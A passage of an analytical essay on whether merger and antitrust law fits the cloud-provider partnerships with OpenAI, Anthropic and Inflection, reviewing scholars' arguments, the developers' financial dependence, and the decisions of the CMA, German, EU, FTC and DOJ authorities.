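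In their own statements, the companies stress their independence and lack of formal rights. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in December 2023 that the partnership had advanced AI while "preserving independence for both companies". Another Microsoft official said that the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was entitled only to a share of profits. Microsoft can no longer make that defence, because it has called itself a major shareholder since the 2025 recapitalisation. Amazon can still make a version of it. In a passage quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it describes its holding in Anthropic as "nonvoting preferred stock". That description is accurate and answers a claim of voting control, but not Hanley's claim about dependence on a supplier.

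### Whether merger law is the right tool

Teodora Groza, who wrote the Stanford Law School article on OpenAI and Microsoft, thinks the CMA was right to conclude that the partnership was not a merger. She argues that merger control should be neither the default nor the primary tool for such deals, because the most serious risks affect the whole market. A merger review covers what one company can do to another, so it is poorly suited to cases where partnerships leave other developers short of computing power or engineers.

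Groza also thinks that dense collaboration can be healthy. The sociologist Walter Powell found that biotechnology firms with few alliances grew more slowly in the 1990s. Four of the eight most valuable biotech firms in 1994 were also among the eleven with the most research partnerships. Successful firms may simply attract more partners, so this doesn't prove that alliances caused the success. If companies can share resources freely, they have less reason to merge. Groza would therefore look at how a deal is designed, and she sees little to worry about if partnerships are open to any startup and are not exclusive.

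Von Thun and Hanley would accept much of this, since exclusivity is among their main complaints. But they disagree with Groza about the law. She thinks it has no meaningful tool for collaborations that are neither mergers nor cartels. They point to the laws on anticompetitive agreements, which cover more than cartels and seem well suited to a concern about contract design.

In their Oxford article, Groza and Oudin add that a developer has more reason to innovate when it deals with its backer through contracts, because it keeps more of the reward for its own success than a division of a large company would. They also warn that reading merger law to cover such deals might stretch it too far. That objection is serious in Europe but weaker in the United States, where Hanley's side can rely on Section 7 as it stands.

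Aishwarya Vaithyanathan, a policy analyst writing in a personal capacity, is closer to Hanley. She argues that merger law focuses on a single moment when one company gains control, while power over AI developers builds up through many smaller deals. A few companies can hold stakes in most of the leading developers without controlling any of them, so on this view the hedging Barnett describes is itself the problem. Vaithyanathan also says that enforcement against abusive conduct usually comes too late, after developers are locked in.

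She considers a broader test that would count accumulated dependence, but admits that a rule broad enough to catch scattered influence would also catch ordinary investment. Von Thun and Hanley's proposal to lower the EU test to material influence has the same problem, and they offer no way to tell the two apart. Section 7 may handle this better than a test of influence can, because it screens stakes by their likely effect on competition.

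One objection comes from Brian Callaci, whom Hanley's own Open Markets Institute has described on its website as its chief economist. In a December 2023 article in The Nation, Callaci argues that talk of a merger obscures how Microsoft exercised power. He says Microsoft already controlled OpenAI through exclusive licences and computing power, so it didn't need to buy the company, and a purchase would have made it answerable for what OpenAI did.

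Callaci compares this with Amazon's use of nominally independent delivery companies. Amazon sets their routes and rates but avoids dealing with a union or paying for road accidents. He writes that in many such arrangements "vertical mergers would be preferable", because an owner at least bears responsibility. He wants limits on companies' use of contracts to control other businesses, along with stronger labour and liability laws.

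If Callaci is right, forcing Microsoft to sell its stake would not remove the source of its power. Hanley has a good reply, because he and von Thun also want authorities to strike down exclusive contracts. Callaci and Hanley, who are colleagues, differ mainly over whether "merger" is a useful description.

OpenAI has since renegotiated the terms that Callaci considered decisive, which weakens his account as well. A subsidiary could not have bargained its way out of its parent's control, so control by contract seems less durable than control by ownership.

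Sumit Sharma, an independent economist and the executive director of the advocacy group NextGen Competition, disagrees with all the writers who doubt merger law. In July 2026 he went further than von Thun and Hanley by calling on American enforcers to make the tech giants sell their stakes in AI developers. He said enforcers should use the FTC's January 2025 staff report on the partnerships as a guide. He thinks Microsoft's 27 percent stake and the trial emails are exactly what the 2023 merger guidelines on partial acquisitions address.

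Sharma is also worried about an AI bubble. Cloud companies invest in developers, then record the developers' cloud spending as revenue and the rising value of their stakes as profit. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and Google's parent, Alphabet, reported about $28.7 billion in similar gains. If one of these companies failed, the losses could spread to the others. This concern may be sound, but it would not help much in court, since Section 7 deals with competition, not financial stability. Sharma also invokes the ban on companies sharing directors, but that seems a weak basis for a case against Microsoft, which gave up its only board observer in 2024.

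### How independent the developers are

OpenAI has become more independent since von Thun and Hanley wrote. It has several cloud suppliers, and Barnett counts 12 AI firms it invested in and eight it bought in 2024 and 2025. Groza notes that OpenAI also agreed to take a stake in CoreWeave, a cloud company whose largest customer was Microsoft.

Vaithyanathan is unconvinced, and writes that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft "never resolved into independence" but turned into a shareholding and a new set of contracts. The cloud spending and revenue share that OpenAI still owes Microsoft support her view. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* also reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on quarterly revenue of nearly $7 billion. A company losing that much needs outside money, though not necessarily from Microsoft.

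Anthropic looks stronger. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the company's filing that revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its operating loss of $567 million was smaller than a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

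Anthropic can also spread its work across suppliers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that assigns each job to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. Since May 2026 the company has also arranged to use computing power from SpaceX, and it plans to lease dedicated data centres under a programme called Anthropic Direct.

But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure. An amended filing on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year from October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate would be $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Anthropic's reserves could cover the gap for some time, but meeting the full commitments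 depends on years of further growth.

Of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Most of the total also goes to companies other than the big cloud providers. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, gives the minimum owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft as $276.2 billion, or about 31 percent. The total therefore reflects Anthropic's dependence on computing power much more than its dependence on its investors.

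But the commitments to those three are unusually hard to get out of. By contrast, Anthropic could cancel most of its agreement with Musk's xAI on 90 days' notice, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The minimum Anthropic owes the three cloud providers also rose by nearly $24 billion between that draft, which Reuters saw in September, and the November filing.

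Obligations of this size give Anthropic some leverage too. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the cloud providers deliver the capacity, and a supplier expecting more than $100 billion has a strong interest in keeping Anthropic in business. With three rival suppliers, Anthropic can also shift new work away from one that treats it badly. No single investor seems able to dictate its strategy.

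Anthropic is still not fully independent of its cloud suppliers. It warned in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. The money to reduce its dependence on them could also come partly from them. Forlini lists Google, at $20 billion, and Amazon, at $15 billion, as Anthropic's largest potential sources of infrastructure financing in 2026 after Broadcom.

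## What the authorities decided

In most of the official inquiries into the partnerships, the authority did not assess harm because it found that merger law did not let it review the deal. None of the decisions below blocked a partnership or attached conditions to one. The dates for two of the British cases come from the timetables in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) and *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

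| Authority | Deal | Dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's Federal Cartel Office | Microsoft and OpenAI | November 2023 | Did German merger law cover the deal? | No; no ruling on harm |
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | January to June 2024 | Had Microsoft gained lasting control? | No; no ruling on harm |
| CMA | Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Was it a merger, and did it harm competition? | A merger, but no competition concerns |
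| CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | August to September 2024 | Was there a relevant merger situation? | No, on size; influence and harm undecided |
| CMA | Google and Anthropic | July to November 2024 | Was there a relevant merger situation? | No, for lack of material influence; no ruling on harm |
| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 to March 2025 | Had material influence become de facto control? | No; no ruling on harm |
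| FTC | All three partnerships | January 2024 to January 2025 | How do the partnerships work? | Staff report; no ruling on legality |
| US Department of Justice | Google's stake in Anthropic | November 2024 to September 2025 | Should Google have to sell it? | The department dropped the request |

The CMA concluded that it had no power to review either Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI or Amazon's with Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025) and ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance* both described these outcomes as clearances, although the CMA had not found either deal harmless. The Inflection deal was the only one it reviewed and cleared on that basis.

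### Britain: Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA twice decided not to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI before it opened an inquiry. In 2019 the deal did not seem to merit one, because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about its new agreements with OpenAI. The CMA again decided not to investigate, because it thought Microsoft had probably held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that.

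The boardroom crisis of November 2023 made the CMA reconsider. Microsoft may have played an important part in Sam Altman's return, which suggested that its influence might have grown into de facto control. The CMA invited comments that December but did not formally launch its inquiry until 4 March 2025, by which time the companies had renegotiated important terms. It announced its decision the next day.

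By the end, no one disputed that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. The CMA based that finding on the size of Microsoft's investment, its role as OpenAI's supplier of computing, and the companies' close working ties. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even this much influence. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's position over five critical inputs and giving examples of how Microsoft had used that position. The CMA blacked out most of the details in the published decision.

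The public text still shows real pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft's control of computing affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with some companies that used other clouds. Internal documents also showed Microsoft using its position as the largest funder to influence OpenAI's commercial policy. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a proposed collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company apparently built its product on OpenAI's API instead. The public text does not explain why, so the episode suggests a Microsoft veto but does not prove one.

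De facto control required more than this. The CMA found that OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. OpenAI had also acted against Microsoft's interests by finding other sources of computing, bringing in new investors and pursuing deals with third parties. Raising $6.6 billion in October 2024, including over $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, made it less dependent on Microsoft's money. The nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten, most of them independent, and Microsoft no longer had an observer on it.

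The CMA examined the Altman episode and called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver". The board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing Altman's dismissal, and Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the directors. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's job offers. But OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board and organised the petition that threatened mass resignations. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's views on the new board were not decisive.

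The contract changes that Microsoft announced in January 2025, six weeks before the decision, influenced the CMA considerably. The CMA wrote that it had reached its overall view "particularly in light of" developments that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for computing. Its detailed analysis was more cautious because the new terms still had important limits. Even after the changes, the CMA thought Microsoft could use computing to exert a high degree of influence.

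The CMA never said whether Microsoft had de facto control before those changes. Its conclusion covers the partnership "in its current form", and an earlier decision might have gone the other way. This makes enforcement difficult, because companies can loosen a contract while an authority is still investigating it. There is no public evidence that Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract to influence the investigation, and the CMA linked the changes to OpenAI's demand for computing power.

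When the CMA began its review, it was concerned that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, which could weaken competition in cloud computing and office software. It was also concerned because OpenAI was a potentially important customer for other suppliers of AI computing, and because both companies developed models and chatbots. The CMA reached no conclusion on these concerns. It stated that its lack of jurisdiction did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

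### Britain: the two Anthropic deals

The CMA decided the Amazon and Google cases less than two months apart, on different grounds. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that the partnership did not meet the size tests for review. Anthropic's British turnover did not exceed £70 million, the threshold at the time. The CMA also tried several ways of defining the companies' products and services, but found no category in which the two together supplied at least a quarter. It therefore left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

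That question would have been worth answering. Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and had the right to consult and advise its management on significant business issues. If anyone might take control of Anthropic, Amazon was also entitled to hear about it first, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA disclosed this right in its *Summary of phase 1 decision* but redacted it from the full decision. The right could put off other buyers, though it doesn't let Amazon run Anthropic.

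In *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same consultation rights. Anthropic bought computing from Amazon as well as Google and sold its models through several channels. The companies' internal documents showed plenty of contact, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google in its commercial decisions.

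Anthropic failed the turnover test in this case too. The CMA did not decide whether the companies met the share-of-supply test, although it noted that they offered two of the world's leading models.

Google's consultation rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only on 18 April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. Von Thun and Hanley complain that the terms of these deals are opaque, and in this case they were opaque even to a regulator with an interest in them.

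Anthropic was much smaller when both decisions were made. If even 1 percent of its sales at the latest rate came from Britain, its British turnover would far exceed the higher threshold in force since 2025. To open another review, the CMA would still need a new deal that gave an investor at least material influence over the company. Google's share purchase in November 2026 is recent enough to examine, but those shares carry no votes.

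### Germany, the European Commission and the Inflection deal

Germany's merger law, like Britain's, can cover influence that falls short of control. In November 2023, the Federal Cartel Office concluded that Microsoft had acquired such influence in 2019, when OpenAI did too little business in Germany for the deal to be subject to review. It said it might re-examine the deal if Microsoft's influence increased. The CMA's reasoning about 2019 was very similar.

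The European Commission ended its merger inquiry because it found that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced this in June 2024 and said the Commission was sending the companies further questions about exclusivity, this time under the rules on anticompetitive agreements. Von Thun and Hanley also recommend using those rules. The questions do not appear to have led to a formal case, and Microsoft has since given up the exclusivity.

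Microsoft did not buy Inflection in their March 2024 deal. But according to Linklaters' *The rise of ‘intelligent’ partnerships*, the CMA accepted that Microsoft had acquired a business, because Inflection's core team had moved to Microsoft with its know-how and Microsoft had gained access to Inflection's intellectual property. The CMA then cleared the deal because Inflection's presence in Britain was too limited to raise competition concerns.

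Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also ordered a review of the Inflection deal. Within a year of a deal's completion, CADE can order a review even if the deal falls below its usual thresholds, so a developer's small turnover in Brazil need not prevent one. The order is not a finding of harm, but together with the British decision, it shows that a deal with an unusual legal form can still fall under merger law. Inflection's staff and technology had moved to the buyer, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic continued to run their own businesses.

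### The United States: a study without a verdict

The FTC took a different route by ordering a 6(b) study of all three partnerships. In January 2024 it compelled the five companies to hand over their agreements, including side letters, and to explain why they had made the deals. They also had to supply:

- evidence of the cloud companies' influence over products, prices, hiring and strategy
- senior managers' analyses of the effects on competition
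- documents about exclusivity and privileged access
- material they had given to other governments' inquiries

The FTC's resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), gives the fullest official account of how the partnerships operated, although it conceals which companies wrote most of the internal documents.

FTC staff found that exclusivity varied between the deals. Several partnerships limited the developer's ability to share the benefits with competing clouds. At least one effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before it was available on its partner's cloud, or from offering a substantially better model there. A cloud company can therefore restrict how a developer competes even when it isn't the developer's only supplier.

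The FTC cited press reports that Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. At the time, Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, with another $4 billion to follow, and Google had invested about $2.55 billion. FTC staff called this "circular spending". One company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed a large cloud commitment as its first reason for the partnership. Another thought it had little to lose, since it could resell the equipment or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

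The FTC's most troubling findings concern sensitive information. Cloud companies received information about their partners' finances, customers and methods for developing models while developing competing models. At least one planned to train its models on its partner's outputs. One of the five companies described a risk that cloud companies would clone their partners' research. The FTC did not establish how much of this information anyone had used to compete.

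The documents also contain evidence for and against von Thun and Hanley's claim that investors lose their reason to compete. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that spending twice on generative AI made no sense, given the company's investment in its partner. This is much stronger evidence for the claim than Cortana's retirement. However, at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a temporary measure until its own model became competitive, and all three investors kept developing models.

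The FTC staff did not decide whether any partnership was illegal, define a market or measure the effect on competition. They had documents from only the five companies and wrote that a proper analysis would need evidence from others in the industry. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, was more definite in the press release, saying that such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of key inputs.

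Two of the five commissioners objected to the part of the report about possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025), joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publication but dismissed that part as speculation based on a short and narrow study. He still thought the FTC should stop Big Tech from weakening a competitive threat by controlling AI innovators, so his objection did not mean he would oppose a future case. He became chair three days later.

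The FTC also has a wider antitrust investigation of Microsoft, covering cloud computing, software licensing and AI. Press reports revealed it in November 2024, and it continued under Ferguson. By early December 2026 it appeared to have produced no public complaint, settlement or announced closure. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, but that is a separate matter about consumer harms and safety incidents.

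The Department of Justice came closest to forcing a sale. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search. That November the department proposed remedies that would have made Google sell its stake in Anthropic, among other AI investments. Anthropic objected that a sale would harm it. In March 2025 the department dropped the demand, citing possible unintended consequences for AI, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. The court's remedies ruling in September 2025 let Google keep its stake.

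That dispute was about how to restore competition in search. The court had not found that the Anthropic investment was itself illegal, and the department's change of position does not establish that the investment was lawful under Section 7.

### How the results compare with Hanley's claims

Von Thun and Hanley are right that the partnerships escaped full merger review. No authority listed here ruled on the effects of any of the three deals under merger law. But the record only partly supports their suspicion that the companies designed the deals to evade scrutiny. Microsoft told the CMA about its 2023 agreements at the time, and the CMA chose not to investigate. Google's side letter is better evidence for their suspicion, because the CMA did not know about the rights it granted for 18 months, though nothing shows that Google was obliged to disclose them.

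The official findings on control are less favourable to von Thun and Hanley. The CMA and the European Commission both rejected the claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and the CMA found that Google lacked even material influence over Anthropic. The CMA did find that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial strategy, which supports their account of Microsoft's power. Its evidence does not support their account on research, which OpenAI directed itself. Amazon's influence over Anthropic remains undecided.

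Harm to competition is the least settled point. None of these authorities determined whether a partnership had harmed competition. The only ruling on competitive effects concerned Inflection, and it depended on the company's small presence in Britain. The FTC's documents make several of von Thun and Hanley's concerns more credible, especially those about restrictive terms and access to a rival's information.
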